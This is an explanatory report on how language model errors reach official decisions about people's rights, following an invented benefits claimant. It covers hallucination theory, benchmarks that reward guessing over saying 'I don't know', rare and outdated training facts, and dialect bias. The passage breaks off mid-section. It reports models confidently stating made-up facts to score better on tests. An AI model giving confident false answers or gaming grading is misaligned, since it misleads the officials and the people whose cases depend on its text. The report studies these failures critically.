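# Language model errors, training data quality and decisions that affect people's rights

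## How a language model comes to inform an official decision

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer requests. ChatGPT is the best-known example. The models write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Public bodies still use them for the paperwork behind decisions about individuals, partly because there is so much of it. The transcript of one asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which reports on a tool for summarising these transcripts. Some police forces draft incident reports with similar software. Parker's *Transcribing trust* (2025) describes 2025 as the year when tools that transcribe and summarise conversations took off in the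 British public sector, including Justice Transcribe and Minute, a note-taker for local councils.

In these uses, an official still makes the decision, but first reads text that the model generated. An error in that text may come from something a stranger posted on the web years earlier.

### Five steps from training text to decision

Rosa Lima, an invented claimant, is 58, has a spinal condition and does a few hours of bookkeeping a week from home. She lives mainly on a disability benefit, which the benefits office is reviewing. Her file runs to 140 pages of medical letters, old assessment forms, pay slips and the transcript of a telephone interview. The caseworker who opens it finds a one-page summary on top, written by a language model. According to the summary, Lima can walk to the shop, takes no painkillers and earns more than the benefit allows. All three statements are wrong, and the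 office cuts her payments.

Developers first gather training text from across the internet, then filter it to remove duplicates and some harmful material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Filtering on that scale is not fact-checking. Suppose the benefit's earnings limit went up two years ago, but hundreds of old web pages still give the lower figure and only a handful give the new one. The mistake about Lima's earnings then starts with those outdated pages.

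The second step is to train the model, which happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting model can continue a text but has had little practice in following instructions. In post-training, developers train it on sample answers, then reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from pretraining, while post-training shapes how it answers, including whether it declines a question when the answer is uncertain.

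Both stages preserve the training text only through its effect on the model's weights, so the model has no library of sources to consult. A claim supported by a thousand good sources and a claim supported by one bad source can therefore appear in its output in the same tone.

This training is over by the time the benefits office uses the model. In step three, the office gives the model the case documents and asks it to summarise them. If a file is long, the software often passes on only parts of it, using retrieval. Retrieval means finding documents or passages and giving them to the model so that it answers from them and not from its weights alone. A common method turns every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and then picks the passages closest to the question. Three things go wrong for Lima at this step. She told the interviewer that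 she can't walk to the shop, but the transcript has "can". The search skips page 96, a surgeon's letter about a planned operation, because the scan is poor. The office has also set up the search to cover the file but not the current rulebook, so the model has only its weights to draw on for the earnings limit.

At step four, the model writes the summary one piece of text at a time. Each piece is a likely continuation of the request, the extracts and the text already written. The model can add something that no document contains or leave out something that matters. The error about Lima's painkillers occurs at this step. The file records a prescription, but the search did not return that page, so the model fills the gap with a sentence typical of such summaries.

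The official carries out step five. Agencies cite this step when they defend the tools. For example, Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces an April 2026 answer to Parliament in which the Home Office minister Alex Norris described the asylum summariser as an aid that decision-makers cannot use to decide a claim. Lima's caseworker also decides for herself. She checks the sentence about the shop against the transcript, finds that they agree, and moves on. She does not look for the surgeon's letter because nothing on the page in front of her indicates that it exists.

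The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a British agency, has published an account of almost exactly this path. The DBS keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, and since 2026 it has used a tool to summarise the referrals it receives. Illingworth (2026) examines the official record in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. One model searches the evidence, another captions the images and a third, OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT OSS 120B, writes the text. The caseworker gets a PDF in which each point cites the document it came from. About 16 people handle some 1,200 cases a month this way. The DBS itself lists "inaccuracies, omissions or unsupported conclusions" among the risks, and its safeguards include automated checks that the summary stays within the retrieved extracts. Illingworth objects that the search may have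 missed a page, in which case the summary could match every extract, pass the checks and cite its sources correctly, but still omit what that page says. Illingworth bases this objection on the tool's design and no actual case is known, but the DBS has published no accuracy figure that would show how often it happens.

### Three sources of error

The three false statements about Lima look alike but have different causes, so fixing one would not fix the other two.

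The wrong earnings limit comes from a fault in the training data. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) attributes such errors to models learning statistical correlations rather than grounded facts. Even a collection of true sentences can cause errors if it is unbalanced. In an experiment the paper cites, for example, models completed Arabic text with ravioli, whiskey and Western women's names. For the same reason, models tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in the training text, which matters more to an asylum office than to most users.

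No web page mentions Lima's painkillers, so the model guessed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They prove that ordinary training would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true, and they expect more errors from realistic text, which contains mistakes. Better data therefore helps, but it cannot eliminate the guessing.

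The sentence about the shop shows a third source of error. The model summarised the transcript correctly, but the transcript was wrong. Technical surveys give this source less attention because they mostly study the model. Lamba and his co-authors, for example, sort causes into data, training and use. In public administration, this source may be as important as the other two. Officials in a hurry also leave gaps in records. *DHS Watchdog Finds 40% Error Rate in Biden-Era Afghan Refugee Asylum Program* (2026), a release in which the government blames its predecessor, reports that an inspector general found a 40% error rate in the asylum files of one American programme for Afghan refugees, and missed chances to link applicants' aliases to other information. The figure covers errors in files, and the share of wrong decisions may differ.

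Machines increasingly write or translate the case documents themselves. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) discusses a British immigration case that involved a witness letter translated by ChatGPT. The health service uses 27 different AI note-takers, and the patient body Healthwatch England found that some get drugs and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Those notes can end up in a benefits file like Lima's. Some transcription tools also use a language model to fill in what the microphone missed. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Hilborne (2026) quotes Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE, who says the makers accepted this hallucination risk "as a design choice" that makes the text read better but may mean more of it is fabricated. Another model can then rely on those guesses when it summarises the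 transcript, and checking the summary against the transcript will not reveal which guesses were wrong.

In practice, these sources of error can combine. Lamba and his co-authors give the example of incomplete training data that does little harm until an unstable method of choosing words compounds the problem. An agency often can't tell whether a model learned a wrong figure in a summary or made it up, especially because many developers disclose little about their training data. The distinction still matters when someone proposes a remedy. Giving the model the current rulebook would have corrected Lima's earnings limit but not the error about the shop, which requires someone to listen to the recording.

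### Hallucination, omission and biased judgement

Errors can be sorted by source to explain where they came from, or by their effect on the text to show an official what to look for.

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support, such as "Lima takes no painkillers." A statement can have one of these faults without the other. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes factuality, whether a statement is correct, from faithfulness, whether it sticks to the input. The sentence about the shop is faithful but false. A tester who compared the summary with the transcript would accept that sentence, while one who phoned Lima would mark it as an error, so they could count different numbers of errors in the same summary.

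An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the summary leaves out, such as the operation in the surgeon's letter. Every summary leaves things out, and which facts are relevant depends on the decision. In ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman imagine a caseworker whose summary fails to mention that the client supports a relative with a severe chronic illness. The caseworker then overestimates the client's time and money, although nothing in the summary is false. They point out that a reader can skip an irrelevant sentence but cannot react to a missing one.

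Biased judgement is harder to see than either. A model might call Lima's account of her pain "inconsistent" but call a man's account "variable" when his file is identical. Each word is defensible on its own, and the caseworker, who sees only one of the files, has no reason to object. The pattern shows up only when somebody runs many matched cases and compares the results.

### Language models and the state's other systems

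Governments used automated systems on people long before language models existed, and public debate tends not to distinguish between the different kinds. A face-matching system compares a photograph with stored images and returns the closest candidates with a score for each. It can offer the wrong person or miss the right one. The agency sets the score that counts as a match, and a higher threshold reduces wrong matches but increases missed ones. A risk-scoring system takes a fixed set of facts about a person, such as previous claims and changes of address, and returns a number or a flag. Its typical error is a false positive, in which a person is wrongly flagged. The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how common the targeted problem, such as fraud, is among the people checked.

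Such systems have few possible outputs, so a tester who has cases with known answers can count the mistakes before anyone relies on the system, though agencies may not do so. Doshi-Velez and Glassman contrast language models with software that counts traffic at a junction. The footage is messy, but one can list in advance the ways the count might go wrong. Nobody can list all the documents that officials will ask a language model to summarise, or all their purposes in asking. The ETHOS article concludes that advance testing can give good reason to worry about such a tool but only weak reason to trust it.

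A language model also differs from an ordinary search engine, which shows the official a document as its author wrote it. EIN, an immigration law information service, quotes a legal opinion on the two Home Office asylum tools, one for summaries and one for searching country information. The opinion stresses that both "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than only indexing existing text.

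For these reasons, we can infer little about AI summaries from a wrongful arrest after a bad face match, or about AI predictions from a good record in note-taking. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025) describes AI as having some potential for administrative work but as not yet reliable for predicting risk. The distinction blurs when an official asks a language model to rate someone's risk from one to ten, because the answer looks like a risk score but lacks the fixed inputs that make an ordinary score testable.

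### What makes a decision high-stakes

Many people get wrong answers from chatbots and come to no harm because they chose the tool, know what they are reading, and can ask someone else, but none of this is true for Lima.

The person affected by the decision had no say in the choice of software, and the office that chose it may have had little information about it. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* reports that British councils buying transcription tools lack detailed information on how the products compare for accuracy or bias. The person affected may also never learn that a model contributed to the decision. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that the Home Office still does not tell asylum claimants when AI summarises their case. Claimants who do not know that a summary exists can hardly ask for it to be corrected.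 Open Rights Group campaigns against these tools, but it drew its findings from ministers' answers and freedom of information requests.

Errors in the record can also be hard to correct. Hilborne cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found that an AI summary in a real social work case recorded suicidal thoughts the person had never expressed. Some of the tools delete the audio within 30 days by default. If a family court relies on the record after that, a parent who denies making a statement has no recording to support the denial. Lefley adds that a parent who did make the statement can blame the software.

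Procedure can reduce the harm from these errors. When the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) proposes to bar someone, that person receives the information against them and has eight weeks to reply before their name goes on a list. This protects against a wrongful bar, but not against a summary that leaves out the one page that should have kept a child's case open, because nobody notifies the child.

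## Why models state falsehoods even when trained on accurate text

No document in Rosa Lima's file supported the sentence about her painkillers, and cleaner training data would not have prevented it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace such guesses to two stages of training. Pretraining leads to falsehoods even when the text is flawless. Their 2025 preprint proves this, building on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). Post-training could remove the guessing, but they argue that the guessing persists because developers compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

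### Judging a statement and generating one

The proof uses a test in which someone asks the model whether a statement is valid. Half the statements come from the training text, which is assumed to contain no falsehoods, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A pretrained model can take this test without further preparation because it assigns a probability to every possible text. A probability above a set threshold counts as a "yes".

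Generating valid text is at least as hard as passing this test, since a model that can't tell a true statement from a false one has no way to write only the true ones. Kalai and colleagues turn the idea into an inequality:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates contains a falsehood.
- The misjudgement rate is the share of the yes-or-no test that the model gets wrong.
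- |V| is the number of plausible texts that are valid and |E| the number that are false. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The threshold in the test is 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts from that group and how often they occur in the training distribution.

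The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a falsehood, that falsehood made up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate. If the model rejects some true statements but is calibrated, it must still produce low-probability texts about as often as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for very little of this output, at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest is false.

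If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, but texts of this kind always state a date, the best a model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and fails half the test. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, which is 99.5%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time, so the bound is close to the actual error rate.

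### Birthdays and the singleton rate

Most of what a model learns either follows patterns, like spelling and grammar, or appears repeatedly, like the name of a country's capital. Arbitrary facts are the problem, because no one can work them out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Predicting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that uses the same skill to make up such sentences and presents them as fact will nearly always be wrong.

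How often a model states falsehoods despite accurate training text depends on how many arbitrary facts the text lacks. Missing facts can't be counted, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of further sightings will be of species not yet on the list. The singleton rate applies this method to training data. It is the number of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of statements of arbitrary facts.

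Suppose the training text states someone's birthday 100 million times. Many of these statements are about Einstein, but 20 million are about people whose birthday appears only once, for example in an obituary. This share, 20%, is called the singleton rate. About a fifth of any further birthday statements would therefore be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A calibrated model produces statements about such people about as often as real text does, but the dates it gives have no basis in its training text. Roughly 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

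Under the theorem, with at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than the singleton rate minus 2/364, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ, where N is the number of training statements and δ measures miscalibration. For 100 million statements and perfect calibration, this floor is about 18%. With a million statements, the sample-size term alone would lower the floor by 12 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate in the 100-million case would stay below about 20.1%, so nobody could prove a much higher floor.

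The method in the proof memorises every birthday in the training text, even one that appears only once, and errs only on people whose birthdays are missing. The proof therefore doesn't establish that models get people wrong if the record names them once. Birthdays that appear once matter because they indicate how many others are missing. Real neural networks are worse at memorising, so they are probably almost as likely to be wrong about a person who appears in one set of council minutes as about a person who appears nowhere. Politicians and footballers are fairly safe from such errors, but the web has little about most of the people whose cases reach a benefits office, and if their birthdays or addresses are there at all, they may be in only one place.

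The singleton rate doesn't account for every invented fact. Models are known for making up references to books and articles, yet a published article usually appears in several places, such as the author's CV and other people's bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for these errors and suspect that limited model capacity is the cause. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops a theory along those lines, in which a model with too little memory to store every fact separately must give some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. Small networks trained on random strings behaved roughly as the theory predicts. When the researchers put more weight on learning the facts, the networks accepted many more non-facts as well.

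Sometimes a model makes errors because its design is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models processing text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training removes some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It could also teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. But developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions, to decide which version of a model is better. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of getting a birthday right gains 0.05 points on average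 by naming a date.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply of "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations would earn 5 or 6.

Accuracy scores can be misleading, as results from two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini had the higher accuracy score, but it gave more than three times as many false answers.

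As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence below which the model should decline to answer. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when c is above t.

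At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, which is a slip.) An answer held with 60% confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to decline. With other thresholds the same answer can be worth giving:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
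| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties of this kind are old, and American and Indian entrance exams have used them. Telling the model the penalty is new. If the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely guesses or one that often guesses can score higher, depending on how large the penalty is. If the question states the penalty, one model can score highest at every penalty level by guessing when the penalty is low enough to justify it and declining to answer otherwise. Developers can also reward abstention directly during training.

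In February 2026 the researchers tried an equivalent scheme on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In each question they offered partial credit of t points for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, which makes answering worthwhile at the same level of confidence. They also added a safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading the safeguard lowered every model's score, and Grok 4's fell from 0.49 to 0.36. With half a point for abstaining, which corresponds to a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every score, and Grok 4's rose from 0.22 to 0.26 on the penalty scale. With credits of 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero on that scale without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on all 4,326 questions.

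This is good evidence that ordinary grading discourages a useful safeguard, but weaker evidence that grading is why models guess. Showing that would require training the same model under both scoring schemes and comparing the results, which the paper doesn't do. Developers can also resist the pressure of leaderboards, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on this test. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint, and an explanation that blames the field's benchmarks is convenient for a developer, but their affiliation doesn't affect the arithmetic by which guessing raises scores.

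### What the proof assumes

The floor applies to calibrated models, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to produce them. Pretraining minimises a measure of prediction error. If a model generated some group of texts too often, scaling down their probabilities would reduce that error, so a model that has settled at a minimum should have a small δ. As evidence from a real system, they cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But those results come from multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala, who cite the same results, acknowledge that their theorem needs calibration across everything a model might state, which may be intractable to measure.

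Abstaining lowers the bound through the same term, δ. A model that always answers the birthday question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but the training text in the example never contains that reply, so δ is 1 and the lower bound on the model's error rate falls below zero. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not have the same effect, because a calibrated model would give that reply only as often as it occurs in the text and guess the rest of the time. A model has to depart from the statistics of its training text to stop guessing, and post-training can make it do so.

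Some models already do well in narrow tests at declining to answer when they don't know. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a trial in which 57 models were asked to classify microbes with made-up names and were explicitly allowed to answer "NA". The models invented a classification in 33.6% of 11,399 queries. The rate was 92% for the worst model and 0.5% for the best, gpt-5-nano. The larger gpt-5 had a rate of 2.5%. Since every name was fake, a model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score, so the trial doesn't measure how often such caution would lead a model to withhold correct answers about real microbes.

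The mathematical result also depends on the facts being suitably arbitrary. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2024 bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by assuming that every unseen statement has the same expected frequency. Facts about real people are more predictable than this assumption implies. For example, someone with a spinal condition is more likely than average to take painkillers. A model can learn this pattern and guess better on average, but its remaining errors then tend to fall on people who don't fit it.

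Direct tests are scarce. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns varied the novelty of the training data in simulations and found that hallucination changed as the theory predicts. Checking this on a commercial model would be much harder. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that modern training data is so large that estimating how often a particular fact occurs is difficult even with full access to the data. Its experiments use invented facts instead, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

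The most important limit for public bodies is that Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors about a text it has in front of it. A checker could compare the output with the text and throw out the mistakes. The singleton floor therefore does not apply to a summary of Lima's file, provided the file contains the answer and the model receives the right page. The argument about grading still applies. Kalai and colleagues observe that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search fails to settle a question, as in the case of Lima's missing prescription.

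### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala write in their introduction that readers should not take this work as proof that language models will always hallucinate, although people often cite it that way and the title suggests it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli do make that general claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), for any computable model, meaning one that a computer could run.

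Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable, and they give a counterexample. A program could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it would never state a falsehood. They agree that some problems, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, defeat every practical algorithm, but "I don't know" is a valid answer there too. Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates answering every question correctly, which no model can do, from avoiding false statements, which a model can do if it declines to answer often enough.

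The counterexample has limited practical relevance, since no benefits office could do much with a program that answers only prepared questions. Other theorists have studied algorithms that learn a "language", defined as a set of valid strings, from examples and then produce new strings. They proved that for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Zhang, 2026) shows that some collections of languages are impossible to generate with a finite number of errors, but possible if the errors continue forever while their share of the output approaches zero. Errors can thus be unavoidable and still extremely rare. No theorem in this debate gives the error rate of a model in actual use, which an official would need to know.

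### Errors on facts the model has

Models sometimes get facts wrong that they can state correctly when asked directly, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, designed a test to separate these errors from gaps in knowledge. They paired scientists with similar careers and had Google's Gemini write a short biography that fitted both people in each pair, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. The model under test had to choose the right scientist from the two names, without web search. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without its reasoning mode. Gemini's lead may be inflated, since Gemini helped write the questions.

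The researchers also asked each model about the decisive facts in separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low thinking setting, answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. Depending on the model and setting, 36% to 80% of all errors occurred where the model had answered both questions correctly. At most 5.5% occurred where it had answered both incorrectly.

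Hu and colleagues think that common associations in the training text override the detail that matters. If a question describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, a model may still answer "Einstein" because his name and the theory occur together so often. They offer a theorem in support, but it assumes that the wording of the question does not shift the odds between the two candidate answers, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A simple preference for famous names doesn't fit the results. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, and every model had a lower error rate on those than on the rest. The researchers suggest that the errors come from specific links between a person and an award or institution, but they could not check this without access to the training data. Their test also forced a choice between two answers, so it doesn't show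 whether a model would have abstained.

When the question included full profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%, and six of the eight model configurations made no errors. That is encouraging for an office that gives its model the documents. The results from a companion set of 500 everyday questions are less encouraging, because models made errors even though the decisive fact was in the question. In one question, an employee has a toll receipt that payroll only needs to scan, while the toll agency needs the original for a refund. Payroll should therefore get a copy, but one model answered that it should get the original. Across the set, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

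## How faults in training data reach the output

The wrong earnings limit in Rosa Lima's summary came from the training text, unlike the guess about her painkillers. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict what people wrote, whether or not they were right, so the model can learn to reproduce faults in the text. Six kinds of fault can reach the output in this way, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

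### Repeated falsehoods

If most pages on a subject repeat the same mistake, that mistake is the most likely continuation, and a model that has learned its training text well will produce it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call such an answer an imitative falsehood in *TruthfulQA*. Learning the training text better should make these falsehoods more frequent, even though it will reduce other errors, such as mistakes in multiplication.

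They tested this prediction with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health and law. The best model, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% truthfully. A person with web access answered 250 of the questions, 94% of them truthfully. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, a larger one answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

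Lin and colleagues tested their first batch of questions on the largest GPT-3 and kept only the 437 that it did not reliably answer correctly, which made low scores likely. The model might have got these wrong because of odd wording rather than popular misconceptions. To check, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. The errors therefore depend on what the questions are about, which suggests that they come from the training text, although the researchers did not retrain a model without the misconceptions.

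Unlike today's chatbots, GPT-3 was not trained with human feedback. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests current chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, based on ten claims.

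The share of false statements in the training text is very unlikely to have doubled in a year. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to two changes by developers, who had made the chatbots decline fewer questions and had given them access to the web. Some of the falsehoods therefore probably came from web pages the chatbots found while answering.

NPR, the American broadcaster, and NewsGuard got a milder result in 2026 with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran or Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results, or 15%. The AI summaries above search results did worse, according to NPR's *AI chatbots may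 be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). The 7% and NewsGuard's 28% come from different questions, so they don't show a trend.

Everyday misconceptions in training data matter more to most public offices than propaganda does. Many people in England believe that a couple who live together for long enough become common-law spouses with rights over each other's property. English law recognises no such status. People have repeated this mistake online for years, so a model may learn it from its training data. A housing officer who uses a model to draft a letter to a tenant's partner is relying on later training to have corrected it.

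### Thin coverage

A model learns a fact gradually, since each page that states it shifts the weights only slightly. If few pages state the fact, the model may complete a sentence about it with whatever is typical of similar sentences. The singleton rate estimates how many facts are missing from the training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) examines facts that are present but rare.

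Researchers took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. These counts only roughly measure how many documents help answer a question. When the researchers read a sample of 300, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

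Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since human raters who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the removal. It had also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but the result is still good evidence that missing documents cause errors.

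Adding more web text of the same kind would do little, because different collections have the same gaps. Rankings of questions by number of relevant documents correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97 across five collections. Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly with model size. The researchers estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on them. BLOOM dates from 2022 and current models know far more, so the rate of improvement with size is more relevant here than the scores.

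Training data can also contain little text in a particular dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models the same reasoning problems in African American English and standard American English, with about 300 samples per condition. Every model family, including GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English version.

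Models split text into chunks of letters, and dialect spellings such as "buildin'" break into more chunks. Yang tested whether this caused the accuracy gap by making nine smaller models read letter by letter instead. The gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so the chunks were not the main cause. Yang then measured how training on a text would change a model's weights. Two versions of the same problem, one in dialect and one in standard English, changed the weights in less similar directions than two unrelated texts in standard English did. A model may therefore apply little of what it learns from standard English to dialect text. Yang used already-trained models, so the study couldn't measure how far adding dialect text to the training data would narrow the gap.

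Scarcity doesn't explain every difference between languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that ten leading chatbots failed on more than half of news questions in Russian and in Chinese, and did better in English. Russian and Chinese both have plenty of text online, so the content of some of that text is a likelier cause than a shortage of it. However, the failure rate also counts replies in which the chatbot gave no answer.

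Asylum claims often depend on facts that only a handful of pages mention, such as details about a village, a clan or a local militia. A model that is reliable about a country's capital and president may be unreliable about these.

### Outdated text

The pages with Lima's old earnings limit may all have been correct when they were written, so filtering out unreliable authors would not remove them. Developers may also have kept copies from earlier years.

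If the limit changed after developers finished gathering text, the training text doesn't contain the new figure. If it changed earlier, the text may contain both figures, and the model may give either. Suppose 300 pages give the old limit and 12 give the new one, all in similar words. A calibrated model with no hint of the date would then give the old limit with a probability of 300/312, or about 96%. Mentioning the year in the question helps only if the pages carry dates, because otherwise the model can't learn which figure belongs to which year.

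The evidence on rare facts supports this account indirectly, since a new rule starts out on few pages. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies to measure the effect of repetition. A model stored about two bits of information per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when each fact appeared 100 times. But the biographies never contradicted each other, so the experiment doesn't show how many new pages it takes to displace an old rule.

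Tests also go out of date. *DISCO* (2025) uses a revised version of TruthfulQA. The benchmark's creators removed outdated questions and made other corrections, leaving the revised version with 791 questions, 26 fewer than the original. Similarly, a tester who marks answers about benefits against last year's rulebook will accept last year's earnings limit as correct.

Checking a model's answers for consistency will not reveal this kind of error. Under Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree, which works best when the model is guessing. In the example above, two independent answers would both give the old limit about 92% of the time and would disagree only 7% of the time. A benefits office is therefore most exposed to this error just after a rule changes, when its staff are also least sure of the new figure.

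### Skewed associations

Training text can mislead a model without containing a false statement. If jokes and insults often pair a dialect with words such as "lazy", the model learns to expect them together. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 models for associations with African American English. They used tweets in the dialect, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and versions in standard American English. They asked the models to make judgements about the speaker, without mentioning race in the prompts.

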